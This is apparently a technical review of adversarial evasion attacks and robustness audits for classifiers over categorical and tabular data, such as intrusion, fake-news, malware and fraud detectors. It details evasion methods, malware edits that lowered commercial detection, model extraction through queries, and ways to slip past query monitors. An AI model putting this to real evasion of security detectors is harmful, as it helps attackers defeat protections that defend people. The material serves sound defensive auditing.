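AdvCat's search uses no domain knowledge, but in its fake-news tests the list of permitted values supplies some. In LIAR, a collection of 12,791 short statements from a fact-checking website, each word can change only to one of its neighbours in Paragram-SL999, a resource for finding word paraphrases. In FakeNewsNet, which has longer articles, a paraphrasing model called SCPN supplies alternative versions of each sentence. Orsini and colleagues write that these neighbours "define the domain-specific rules" for the search. The assessor receives only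 index numbers, but other researchers had already built a good deal of knowledge of English into Paragram-SL999 and SCPN.

Even these rules allow alterations that change the correct answer. For example, replacing "most" with "many" from a list of similar words can make a false claim true, in which case the classifier is right to change its verdict.

The intrusion tests have no such list. The attack may change up to five of the ten entries the detector examines, and any event can replace any other. Orsini and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers can compromise the systems that carry or store logs. They cite Pierazzi and colleagues for the claim that such tampering evades detectors, but those experiments alter Android apps rather than logs. The assumption may still be reasonable, but an attacker with that much access might not need five careful swaps, because they could delete the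 entries or copy in an ordinary session. A limit of five swaps makes sense only if some other check would detect a larger change, and the paper doesn't describe one.

An intruder with no access to the log can still influence it by behaving differently. Extra harmless actions add harmless entries, but the entries produced by the break-in remain. Suppose the break-in forces eight of the 20 entries in a sequence, and the attacker has a budget of five alterations. There are 792 ways to choose five of the other 12 entries, compared with 15,504 if all 20 could be altered. Keeping the forced entries fixed therefore removes about 95 per cent of the alterations that use the whole budget, which reduces the computation needed for the search and makes it more realistic.

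AdvCat's optional plug-in can handle this rule because the user can list which features the search may change. The paraphrase tests show that the user can also restrict the values for each feature. Neither restriction can express a rule that links two entries, such as requiring every logout to follow a login.

### Transformations supplied by the user

*URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source toolkit from IBM for attacking classifiers, whatever type of input they take. It relies on the user to specify what keeps an altered input realistic. The user writes a configuration file listing the permitted transformations and any limits on them, and can also supply functions that repair dependencies between values. For example, if the third number in a record must equal the sum of the first two, a function can recalculate it after every change.

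The toolkit then searches a graph in which inputs are nodes and transformations are edges, much as Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues did. Its search is faster than theirs but is not guaranteed to find the evasion that takes the least effort. Its main method, beam search, keeps only the few best-scoring inputs at each step.

The first of three case studies concerned mortgage applications, where the attack could make up to two changes across seven categorical fields. When the search tried every available change at each step, it evaded a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network every time. It succeeded on 92 per cent of applications against a decision tree and 58 per cent against a gradient-boosted ensemble. But the seven fields include age, gender and race, which an applicant can misstate but not change. Half of the 2,000 test applications also started out as approved, so the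 attack was trying to get those rejected. A lender would want to know if changing the race field alone flips a decision, but that tests for discrimination rather than evasion. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that the altered inputs are correct according to the user's own definition.

In the second study, the classifier detected algorithm-generated domain names, which malware uses to find the server that controls it. URET changed the classifier's answer on 85 per cent of names by inserting, deleting or replacing at most three characters. Because the classifier works from 20 numbers calculated from each name, the researchers also ran an image attack on these numbers and then looked for real names whose numbers moved in the same direction. This method succeeded on 56 per cent of names and took 23 seconds per name, compared with 0.4 seconds for the first. The researchers suggest that some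 sets of numbers produced by the image attack correspond to no possible name.

They then tried to strengthen this classifier with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, and attacked the resulting classifier with realistic names.

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary names | Accuracy under realistic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original names only | 92% | 19% |
| With altered feature vectors | 82% | 29% |
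| With altered names | 92% | 45% |

Training on the unrealistic vectors would have lowered ordinary accuracy by ten percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by ten. Training on the altered names raised accuracy under attack by 26 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Part of this advantage probably comes from using the same toolkit for training and testing, and the best of the three classifiers still failed on more than half of the names. The attack also doesn't account for the malware having to compute the altered name by itself, which would require the attacker to build the edits into the generating algorithm.

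The third study altered real Windows malware with six kinds of edit that should preserve its function, such as adding or renaming sections. The researchers used HopSkipJump to find feature vectors that fooled the classifier, then searched for a sequence of up to three edits that moved each file towards its vector. This worked on 38 of 93 files. When they submitted the 38 files to VirusTotal, which runs dozens of commercial detectors, the average detection rate was 58 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the originals. One detector caught only 6 per cent. The classifier's owner could hardly dismiss these files as artefacts of the feature space, because other companies' products had missed them too.

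### Rules written as formulas

URET's user describes the moves that an attacker can make. Another approach is to describe the rules that a valid record must obey and let the attack make any change that keeps the record valid. CAA, the attack by Cordy and co-authors that combines gradients with a search, takes this approach. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) explains how CAA turns each rule into a penalty. For instance, a web address can't be shorter than the hostname inside it. If an altered record has a hostname of 30 characters and an address of 25, the penalty could be the difference, 5, and it falls to zero once the record obeys the rule.

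The gradient half of CAA maximises the classifier's error minus the penalties, and repairs the record after every step. If that fails, a genetic algorithm produces many altered records and keeps those that come closest to fooling the classifier with a small change and no broken rules. The genetic algorithm needs no gradients, so an assessor could run it on a private model that returns confidence scores. With 100 generations of 100 new records each, it would take about 10,000 queries per input, less than half the number UCBS needs for one log sequence.

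*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks on five datasets. An alteration that broke a rule counted as a failed attack. The table shows the range of accuracies for five architectures after standard training.

| Task | Features | Rules | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95–98% | 0–95% |
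| Credit scoring | 28 | 9 | 66–70% | 0–54% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 93–99% | 93–97% |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 | 93–94% | 9–58% |
| Survival in intensive care | 186 | 31 | 72–80% | 5–61% |

On phishing addresses, the five architectures were within two percentage points of one another in ordinary testing but 49 points apart under attack. The rules in these datasets describe both the data's format and the attacker's limits. In the botnet data, for example, one kind of rule caps packet size, and another prevents the attacker from reducing the number of connections.

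Simonetto and colleagues also attacked the networks without applying the rules. After standard training, a network's robustness to that attack was unrelated to its robustness when the rules applied. After adversarial training with extra synthetic data, the two were related for three of the five architectures. An owner who used an unconstrained attack to choose between networks with standard training might therefore do no better than choosing at random. Simonetto and colleagues list FEAT among the attacks that handle categories but ignore relationships between features, and say researchers tested these attacks only on purely categorical data.

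The researchers call the malware models completely robust, but the attack may have failed to find valid alterations. They also say that the data is hard to attack because most of its 24,222 features appear in every rule. Pierazzi's and Eykholt's groups both evaded malware detectors by editing the files themselves, although those were different detectors.

Tabular foundation models, a newer type of model, are also vulnerable to constrained attacks. They are pretrained on synthetic tables and then classify new records using labelled examples, with no further training. On the credit data, Djilani and colleagues found that two of them were only 8.5 and 10.2 per cent accurate under CAA, compared with 52.6 per cent for the most robust specialised model.

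### Learning the rules from the data

In what they describe as an extensive review, Simonetto and colleagues found only five public datasets that met their criteria. These included real data, two classes, and rules that were either stated or implied by the feature definitions. The small number supports Bao and colleagues' complaint that rules take a lot of work to write.

CaFA, an attack that Djilani and colleagues describe, mines rules from the data, so nobody has to write them by hand. It looks for combinations of values that never occur together, attacks the feature vector, and then moves the result to a nearby record that obeys those rules. Djilani and colleagues couldn't use it in their own experiments because its mining step can't handle too many rules.

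Mining would suit AdvCat because mining can work on integer codes. Without knowing what either event means, an assessor could notice that event 512 never directly follows event 511. But a pair may be missing from the data only because it is rare. With 1,103 events, there are about 1.2 million possible neighbouring pairs. The 242,467 sequences in the intrusion data contain about 4.6 million pairs, an average of fewer than four for each possible pair, and common events will account for most of them. A rule against every unseen pair would forbid many sequences that could easily happen. It would also forbid anything new an attacker might do, which is the kind of threat Bao and colleagues had in mind when they mentioned zero-day attacks.

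### Counting costs instead of changes

Some alterations are possible but not worth their cost to an attacker. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue that the budget for an attack on tabular data should be set in money rather than in the number or size of changes. For a dataset of card payments, they estimate that it costs a fraudster $0.10 to disguise the type of device, $0.20 to use another email domain and $20 to get a different type of card. A budget of one change would let the fraudster switch cards for $20 but not alter both the device type and the email domain for $0.30.

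The researchers also account for the attacker's gain, which for a card payment is the transaction amount. The attacker goes ahead only if the gain minus the cost reaches some minimum profit. A $20 card is worth buying for a $2,000 fraud but not for a $15 one, so the budget differs from one input to the next.

At each step, their greedy attack makes the change that raises the classifier's score most per dollar. They compared it with uniform-cost search, which finds the cheapest possible evasion. Against one neural network for detecting fraud, the greedy attack cost only 3 per cent more than the minimum on average. Across all three types of model, the typical attack cost the minimum, though a few cost over 100 times as much. This is good evidence for greedy search, but only on a small problem, since the attacker could change just three fields.

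An attacker could alter nearly every payment in the test data to evade that neural network, at an average profit of $125. For home loans, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. These figures overstate the attacker's gain because they count the whole payment or loan as profit and leave out the risk of being caught.

The owner has to estimate the attacker's costs, and Kireev and colleagues based some of their estimates on darknet market prices. They point out that a lower bound is enough, because a classifier that withstands a cheap attack also withstands a more expensive version of it. But a wrong bound can leave attacks highly profitable, as happened when they trained classifiers against a small budget and attacked them with a much larger one. In one case, training against an attacker with a fixed budget increased the profits of an attacker who weighed costs against gains.

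Pricing changes to an input also doesn't remove the need to define the feasible set. For simplicity, the researchers avoided features that depend on one another and picked the changeable ones by hand. A classifier's owner can also use that list as a defence, by blanking out every feature on it. For detecting Twitter bots, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5 to 77.3 per cent and left the attacker nothing to change, so the researchers saw no room for a better defence. For card payments, it lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. An owner who knows which features an attacker controls should probably try this before paying for an attack.

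### One intrusion detector, with and without rules

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* gives the most direct comparison of attacks with and without constraints. It introduces a tool called AURORA and tests it on a tree ensemble that classifies network traffic with 99.74 per cent accuracy. The ensemble uses two numerical features, including the number of bytes sent, and two categorical features, the protocol and the connection state. The researchers attacked 1,000 records. The constrained attacks rounded byte counts to whole numbers and kept only one active value in each categorical field. The table shows the share of records whose predicted class changed.

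| Attack | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| A2PM | not applicable | 89.2% |

(A further attack changed no predictions in either version.) A2PM draws on the distribution of the real data and has its limits built in. It changed more predictions than any unconstrained attack, and took 0.17 seconds instead of more than three minutes. The other two attacks applied the rules only after they had finished, which can push a record back to its correct class. Poor design therefore partly explains their lower rates, and the researchers plan to enforce the rules at every step.

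Leaving out the rules can make a classifier look weaker or stronger, depending on how the assessor counts invalid records. If every changed prediction counts, HopSkipJump appears nearly twice as effective without rules. AURORA discounts implausible records, which cuts the 81.8 per cent to 0.12. On its overall robustness scale of 0 to 100, the detector's worst-case scores were 73 against the unconstrained attacks and 13 against the realistic ones.

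The rules explain only part of that 60-point gap, because A2PM was only in the realistic group. Without A2PM, that group's worst-case score would be about 56 by the study's formula. Adding the rules to the same attacks therefore accounts for about 17 points of the gap, and including A2PM, a better attack, accounts for the other 43.

FEAT and AdvCat would do well by this study's standard for categories because they replace one whole category with another, so they never produce a field with two active values or none. But the standard is low, since it doesn't require an altered record to describe an attack that still works, and it omits rules that link different features, which the researchers leave to future work.

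### The case for attacking without rules

An unconstrained attack takes little work to set up, and an assessor can start on coded data without interviewing anyone. It also avoids a serious risk that hand-written rules may forbid something the attacker can do. A limit on the number of changed features would have ruled out many code transplants like those Pierazzi's group used. A rule that a fraudster changes a payment amount only slightly would exclude an evasion that raises it from $200 to $2,000. Such mistakes make a classifier look safer than it is, and nobody may notice until a real attack.

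Another reason to leave the rules out is that permitting more alterations can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. If a complete search without rules finds no way to evade the classifier on some input, then no realistic alteration of that input will evade it either, whatever the right rules are. An exact method for tree ensembles can sometimes give an owner this assurance.

The argument doesn't hold for a search that may miss evasions. Suppose an unconstrained greedy attack succeeds on 70 of 100 inputs. Robust accuracy without rules is then at most 30 per cent, but its exact value is unknown. Robust accuracy with rules is at least as high as that value, so it could be anywhere between zero and 100 per cent until someone checks whether the 70 altered inputs are realistic. This uncertainty may help explain why Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between the two measurements.

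The classifier's owner can check whether the altered inputs are realistic. FEAT evaded the classifier on 92 per cent of intrusion sequences, so an audit of 1,000 would produce about 920 altered sequences to review. At three minutes each, an analyst would need 46 hours. But many would fail for the same reason, such as a missing entry that the break-in always produces. The analyst could reject a few, tell the assessor not to alter that entry, and have the attack rerun. After several rounds, the owner would still have written domain rules, but only those that the search had shown to matter.

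### Agents that write the rules

When Bao and colleagues made their argument about how much work rules take, in 2022, language-model agents could not yet do much programming. Knowing which rules are true is harder than encoding them, which is now a small job for an agent. TabularBench accepts relations between features in a readable format, and URET needs a configuration file and perhaps a few short functions.

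Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested a related skill in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents try to break defences against adversarial examples. Their agent broke 75 per cent of the defences written as exercises but only 13 per cent of those from real research code. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are out of date. The benchmark also leaves out domain rules, because its defences protect image classifiers, for which researchers usually limit the change to each pixel instead of defining a feasible set.

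An owner can automatically check whether an agent's rules are too strict by testing them on genuine data. For example, if the agent proposes that every logout must follow a login, but genuine sequences break this rule, the rule is too strict. This check can't find rules that the agent forgot, because genuine sequences obey them. The omission shows up only when the attack exploits it and someone recognises the result as impossible.

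Agents might also make many of the rules unnecessary by altering the real object instead of the data recorded from it. An agent could rewrite the script for a known intrusion, run it on an isolated test network, and send the resulting log to the classifier. If the intrusion still succeeds, the log is realistic because it records a real intrusion. This would be slow, since every query requires a full run. At one minute per run, the 2,500 queries that FEAT-B averaged on the intrusion data would take about 42 hours for one sequence, although running several copies of the network in parallel would shorten this. The method also requires a working example of the intrusion, which an owner won't have for a zero-day attack.

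Both uses conflict with how AdvCat protects data, because the agent needs the meanings of the integer codes. It would have to run on the owner's side, where it could read the real event names. The owner could then send the agent's rules to the assessor in the same codes as the data.

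## How the service works, from query access to report

AdvCat's integer codes are part of a longer workflow. As Orsini and colleagues describe it, an audit of an intrusion detector would go roughly like this:

1. The owner selects test sequences, replaces every event with an integer, and sends the assessor the coded sequences with their correct classes. The owner can also list the entries that the assessor may change.
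2. The owner opens a query interface. The assessor submits a coded sequence and receives the predicted class and the classifier's confidence. The classifier works on real events, so the interface has to translate the codes back first.
3. The assessor chooses a search method, a perturbation budget and a time limit, then attacks each sequence in turn.
4. The assessor compares the detector's performance before and after the attack and sends the owner a report.

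If there are more than two classes, the interface has to return a score for each of them, or the assessor can't calculate the margin.

### Choosing the search and its limits

Orsini and colleagues suggest choosing among AdvCat's three searches according to the computing resources available. In their tests, UCBS consistently needed the fewest queries and FSGS the most, but FSGS didn't always do the most damage. On the short political statements in LIAR, with changes limited to 10 per cent of the words, SGS lowered the accuracy of all six classifiers slightly more than FSGS did, perhaps because FSGS ran out of time more often.

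The speed of the interface matters too. At ten queries a second, attacking 1,000 of the 20-entry log sequences could take UCBS 26 days, and five full rounds of FSGS could take 22 months. A time limit prevents this but can distort the results. Orsini and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per log sequence in experiments run on a workstation with two graphics cards. Over an interface that answers ten queries a second, that limit would allow 600 queries, less than 3 per cent of UCBS's first pass, and many sequences would survive only because the search had hardly begun. A limit on queries would be fairer, because a slow connection wouldn't make the classifier look more robust.

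On FakeNewsNet, AdvCat's budget is either 35 or 45 per cent of each article's sentences. But more than 30 per cent of the articles have fewer than three sentences, and 35 per cent of a two-sentence article is 0.7 of a sentence. The paper doesn't explain how it rounds this. One classifier's accuracy fell to 13 per cent, which is hard to explain if the search left all the short articles unchanged, so the real budget for some of them was probably at least half the article.

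### What a report contains

One of the fake-news detectors was a small neural network that represents words with word2vec, a standard set of embeddings. With a budget of 35 per cent and an hour per article, each search could take up to six and a half days on the 157 test articles. The core of the report on this detector looks like this, with the percentage changes as Orsini and colleagues give them:

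| | Accuracy | F1 score | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| After FSGS | 0.55 (−40%) | 0.54 (−41%) | 0.34 (+1030%) |
| After SGS | 0.54 (−41%) | 0.53 (−42%) | 0.35 (+1060%) |
| After UCBS | 0.57 (−38%) | 0.55 (−40%) | 0.32 (+700%) |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of real articles that it flags. A full report also gives the average number of queries and running time per input. For intrusion detectors, it adds the detection rate, the share of abnormal sessions that the detector flags.

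An owner should read the absolute figures and ignore the percentages. A rise from 0.04 to 0.34 is 750 per cent, not the listed 1,030, so the FSGS and SGS rows seem to use a different starting value from the UCBS row. In another table, an intrusion detector's false-positive rate rises from 0.0013 to 1.00, and the listed change of +99% is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is about 770-fold, and the neighbouring column uses relative increases.

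AdvCat attacks every test input, whatever its class, so the false-positive rate rises when the search alters a real article until the detector calls it fake. Someone spreading fake news has no reason to do that. The detector's owner mainly needs to know how many altered fakes get through, which the fake-news tables don't show. If the test articles had the same mix of real and fake as the whole dataset, the detector caught an estimated 43 per cent of the fakes after FSGS, down from 86 per cent before.

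Each search gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the tightest bound in the table is 0.54. If the three searches succeeded on different articles, counting an article as vulnerable when any search succeeded would give a tighter upper bound. Calculating it requires the results for each article.

Commercial reports can be more detailed. In its documentation, *Traditional ML Red Teaming*, Dreadnode says that its service, which attacks classifiers through their query interfaces, reports a separate finding for each attack. According to Dreadnode, each finding includes the original and new class, the number of features changed, the number of queries used, and a curve showing how the alteration shrank during the search. For text, it also marks which words changed. The owner can look through a sample of the search's intermediate steps as well. These details would be more useful for repairing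 a classifier than AdvCat's averages.

### Copying a model through its answers

Orsini and colleagues say that query access safeguards the owner's intellectual property. It hides the parameters from the assessor, but the answers to queries can be enough to copy a model. NIST's *Motivation*, a page explaining why the institute built the testing platform Dioptra, lists attacks that recover a model's parameters to replicate it.

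Copying is easiest with a linear model. Suppose a malware classifier were a logistic regression on 5,000 yes/no features. Its confidence p that a program is malicious would satisfy

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀₀₀x₅₀₀₀,

where each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Submitting a report with every feature set to "no" reveals b, and switching on one feature at a time reveals the weights. The assessor would have an exact copy after 5,001 queries, as long as the interface didn't round the scores. FEAT averaged more queries than that to find a single adversarial example on the malware reports.

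Copying a neural network takes more work, and the copy is only approximate. Dreadnode offers this as a separate test. It trains a surrogate on the classifier's answers and measures how often the two agree on inputs that the surrogate hasn't seen. The example in its documentation uses 2,000 queries on a fraud detector. A UCBS audit of 1,000 log sequences would produce up to 22 million answers, but they would all concern small changes to the same 1,000 sequences, so the copy might be inaccurate on other inputs. The owner's interface has recorded all the answers, so the owner can measure the risk before the assessor does anything with them, by training a copy in-house and checking how closely it matches the original.

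### What coded data can reveal

A copy made during an AdvCat audit would accept only codes, so the assessor couldn't run it on real logs without knowing what the codes meant. But the assessor may be able to break the codes. If 512 stands for the same event in every sequence, an assessor who knows which events are common on most networks can count how often 512 occurs and guess its meaning. Coded news articles are even easier to decode, because the originals are public and an article's pattern of repeated words may identify it.

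Health records carry a more serious risk. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) gives the example of a medical record with the name removed but the zip code, birth year and sex left in. Anyone can look for a match in a public voter roll, which lists the same fields with names. NIST cites research from 2000 which found that three such fields could identify 87 per cent of people in the United States. Coding the values makes matching harder, but an assessor could probably still recognise some fields. For example, a field with only two values in nearly equal numbers might well be sex.

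The owner could make the codes much safer by drawing new ones for every field of every input, though Orsini and colleagues don't propose this. Event 512 in the third entry of one sequence would then be unrelated to event 512 anywhere else. The assessor could no longer count events across sequences, and it would be much harder to combine the answers into one copy of the model. AdvCat's searches would work just as well, because they attack each input separately and need only the number of values each field can take and its current value. However, the assessor couldn't mine the data for rules or train a surrogate to help with the attack.

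### Who decides what is realistic

Codes that protect the data better also make it harder for the assessor to judge the results. Only the owner can tell whether an altered sequence still describes an intrusion, and the owner usually wants the classifier to do well in the audit.

If the owner's analyst rejected 800 of 920 evading sequences as impossible, the assessor couldn't dispute it. The report could give the number of vulnerable sequences as 920 out of 1,000, which may be far too high, or as 120, which depends entirely on the owner's word.

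As a compromise, the owner could translate a random sample of 50 of the 800 rejected sequences for an independent analyst who has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the analyst agrees with every rejection in the sample, it's unlikely that more than about 6 per cent of all the rejections were wrong. This exposes 50 sequences instead of all 1,000. The assessor has to choose the sample, and only after the owner has committed to a list of rejections. Otherwise, the owner could reject awkward cases outside the sample.

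### Enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Privacy-enhancing technologies, as NIST calls them, could reduce the need for trust on both sides. One example is a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps data encrypted from the rest of the machine and can certify which program it's running. The owner could load the model and the real data into an enclave, the assessor could load the attack, and only the report would come out.

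Running the attack in an enclave would resolve much of the conflict between confidentiality and realism, because the attack could read the real event names and apply domain rules without showing them to the assessor. It could also use gradients, so the assessor could run a white-box method like FEAT on a private model. But the two sides would have to agree on what the report may contain, since listing successful alterations reveals some of the data, while giving only averages leaves the owner unable to fix anything. Enclaves also offer less protection against someone with physical access to the machine, so it matters who hosts it.

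A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. NIST's example is proving that you're over 18 without giving your age. In an audit based on query access, the owner controls the interface and could connect it to a sturdier model than the one in use. A zero-knowledge proof could address this weakness. The owner would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, then prove that each answer came from the model with that fingerprint.

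Such a proof takes far more computation than the answer, so proving hundreds of thousands of answers per input would be impractical. The assessor could instead demand proofs for a random sample, chosen after the answers arrive. If the owner had falsified 1 per cent of the answers, 300 random checks would find at least one false answer with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The proofs wouldn't show that the model with this fingerprint is the one that guards the network, or that an altered log makes sense.

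Few organisations are ready for any of this. NIST's June 2026 webinar reported that organisations struggle with every step of deploying privacy-enhancing technologies, that very few case studies exist, and that most deployments serve a single purpose.

In a test that NIST ran in 2025, attackers tried to work out whether particular DNA sequences had been in the training data of models that classify soybeans and dogs. Some of the models had been trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to hide each individual's contribution. The best attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time against the most vulnerable model, and attacks worked about equally well on models with very different amounts of noise, including none. While designing the test, the organisers found that such attacks still worked on models with so much noise that they could no longer classify anything. These models were meant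 for sharing between institutions, so the results don't carry over directly to an audit by query, but an owner shouldn't assume that adding noise will protect the training data.

### The bare model or the deployed system

An owner can let the assessor query the classifier directly or require them to go through the defences around it. The choice can greatly change the result. If the deployed system accepts 100 queries a day from each user, UCBS would need about seven months for one log sequence, and FEAT-B would average 25 days. The assessor would therefore report that almost no attacks succeeded.

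Some systems also monitor queries for signs of an attack. A search keeps altering the same input, so its queries tend to resemble one another. A monitor can store recent queries and look for near-copies. Some monitors keep a separate record for each account or network address, which an attacker can get around by using several accounts or addresses. Others compare queries from all users. Once the monitor detects an attack, the system can refuse to answer or return misleading answers.

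In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues studied such defences on image classifiers that return only labels. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adapt the attack to the defence. They concluded that active defences are needed in addition to more robust models, but that adaptive attacks can circumvent these defences, so the defences have to adapt too. If a monitor stops an ordinary attack, the assessor has therefore learned little about how the system would withstand a determined attacker.

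Log data may be harder to monitor than images. A monitor that looks for near-copies could raise many false alarms on logs, because two ordinary network sessions might differ by a single entry, while two unrelated photographs almost never match closely.

The assessor does better to test the bare model first, without rate limits or monitors, because these defences do nothing against an attacker who searches for an alteration on a surrogate model and sends only the finished version. The owner may also change the defences later without commissioning another audit. But testing the bare model can give the assessor more information than any real attacker would have. An intruder may never learn whether the detector rated a session urgent, let alone how confident it was.

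An audit can test the model both with and without its monitor with little extra work. The assessor attacks the bare model and records every query, and the owner then replays the queries through the monitor to see how early it would have raised an alarm. If the monitor catches the attack, the assessor tries again with a search designed to avoid detection, for example by spreading the queries over many accounts and mixing in ordinary sequences. The assessor should confirm every success on the bare model, because a system that returns misleading answers may make a failed evasion look successful.

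### Tools and services available now

Several organisations offer tools or services for attacking classifiers. What follows is mostly what the makers claim about their own products.

Microsoft's *Counterfit* is a command-line tool that combines several existing attack libraries. Microsoft lists text, image and tabular targets, including a credit card fraud detector, so the tool isn't limited to language models. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) announced updates to it alongside a framework for auditing AI systems. The tool no longer seems to be maintained, as Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to its code to October 2023.

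IBM started the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox library and, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, donated it to the Linux Foundation. Its documentation claims support for "all data types", including images, tables, audio and video, and for many kinds of classifier, including tree ensembles. The library has a wrapper for models that the assessor can only query. The documentation describes the library as under continuous development. The latest version listed by pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a download tracker, dates from July 2025, and OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* dates the last code change to December 2025.

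Assessors who use the library should be careful about loading other people's models, though those with only query access have no model file to load. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw, present up to the July 2025 version, that lets a malicious model file run its own code when one of the library's components loads it.

NIST's *Dioptra* is a platform for organising and recording tests, and users can add attacks as plug-ins. NIST says version 1.1.0 is still being improved and developed, and lists third-party auditing among Dioptra's intended uses. The platform can be used to test classifiers, but NIST's examples mainly involve images. At the June 2026 webinar, NIST demonstrated evasion attacks and reported work on a model that classifies errors in genetic data. Dioptra saves a snapshot of everything that goes into an experiment, which would help if an owner and an assessor disagreed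 about a result.

Dreadnode's service is aimed at classifiers such as fraud scorers and image or sentiment models. It accepts numeric inputs or text, and at least one of its attacks, HopSkipJump, needs only the classifier's predicted labels. Trail of Bits, a security company, reviews the whole process of building and running a model, and also offers threat modelling and AI red teaming. Its description doesn't mention data types or evasion tests of classifiers, so an owner would have to ask about both.

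None of these makers lists a general search over unordered categories like the ones in AdvCat. Counterfit and Dreadnode include attacks that replace words, but most of these rely on knowledge of the language. Their numeric attacks don't suit event codes. URET, IBM's other toolkit, can handle categories if the user supplies the transformations. An assessor could add such a search without much work, because Orsini and colleagues published AdvCat's code and Dioptra can import existing Python packages.

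## What the results show and what they cannot show

Orsini and colleagues tested AdvCat on ten fake-news detectors and on DeepLog, a published intrusion detector that they trained on two collections of logs. Accuracy fell sharply in every case, often to nearly zero.

### AdvCat's experiments

The FakeNewsNet collection contains 369 fake and 409 real news articles. The researchers trained on 544 of them, used 77 for validation and attacked the remaining 157. Two of the four detectors used word2vec, and the other two used BERT, a 2018 language model that represents each word based on the words around it. The table shows the detectors' accuracy when the attack could change 35 per cent of an article's sentences.

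| Detector | Before | FSGS | SGS | UCBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, simple network | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| word2vec, LSTM | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| BERT, simple network | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| BERT, LSTM | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The researchers merged LIAR's six truth ratings into two classes. They trained the six detectors, which used either BERT or GloVe word embeddings, on 10,240 statements and tested them on 2,551. Before the attack, the detectors' accuracy was between 0.57 and 0.62. When the attack could change 10 per cent of the words, accuracy fell to between 0.07 and 0.20 under FSGS and between 0.12 and 0.33 under UCBS.

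DeepLog is an LSTM that learns from normal sessions to predict the next log entry from the previous ten. A prediction counts as correct in top-1 mode if DeepLog ranked the actual next entry as most likely, and in top-9 mode if it ranked that entry among the nine most likely. The HDFS logs come from a data-processing system running on more than 200 cloud machines. The IPS logs come from an intrusion prevention system, like those in FEAT's experiments. The attack could change up to five of the ten entries and had a 60-second time limit.

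| Logs and mode | Before | FSGS | SGS | UCBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS, top-1 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| HDFS, top-9 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.085 | 0.36 |
| IPS, top-1 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IPS, top-9 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

### Three attacks on the same detector

The second row of the DeepLog table shows why a failed attack proves little. With the same detector, logs, budget and time limit, accuracy under attack is 0.00, 0.085 or 0.36, depending on the search. An assessor who ran only UCBS, which needs the least computation of the three, would have reported that more than a third of the predictions withstood five changes, although FSGS shows that practically none do.

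The successes don't depend on the search in this way, because anyone with access to the detector can check an altered sequence with a single query.

The assessor can't correct for missed evasions by subtracting a standard amount, because the gap between the searches varies too much. On the IPS logs in top-9 mode, UCBS was within half a percentage point of FSGS.

UCBS may have done badly on HDFS because its reward doesn't fit the top-9 test. The reward is the highest confidence the model gives to any one wrong event, but a top-9 prediction fails only if at least nine wrong events rank above the right one. An alteration that gives one wrong event a confidence of 0.99 earns nearly the maximum reward and can still leave the right event in second place. The paper doesn't mention adapting the reward for the top-9 test.

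### False alarms and missed intrusions

In use, DeepLog raises an alarm when the actual next event is missing from its list of predictions. The fall from 0.99 to 0.00 therefore means an attacker can make ordinary events look suspicious. Some intruders might want to overwhelm analysts with false alarms, but most want an abnormal session to pass as normal.

In a separate test on HDFS, DeepLog labelled a whole session normal only if every ten-entry window in it passed. Before the attack, in top-9 mode, it flagged 55 per cent of abnormal sessions and 0.13 per cent of normal ones. After FSGS had altered 30 per cent of the windows, it flagged none of the abnormal sessions and all of the normal ones. After UCBS, the detection rate was 2.6 per cent.

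A fall in the detection rate from 55 per cent to zero is serious, but the detector already missed 45 per cent of unaltered intrusions.

The test also allows far more tampering than a budget of five changes per window suggests. The shortest sessions have about 100 entries, which gives 90 overlapping windows. Thirty per cent of these is 27 windows, and five changes in each comes to 135, more than the session has entries. Because the windows overlap, most entries belong to ten of them. If the search attacks each window separately, it may give the same entry different values in different windows, which no real log could contain. Orsini and colleagues don't explain how they handled this.

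### Detectors with little to lose

The LIAR detectors were poor even before any attack. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that about 54 per cent of the test statements belong to the larger class, so a program that always chose that class would be about 54 per cent accurate. The six detectors were only 57 to 62 per cent accurate. The paper also reports AUCs of 0.46 to 0.50 for the three GloVe detectors. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random member of the positive class higher than a random member of the other class, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

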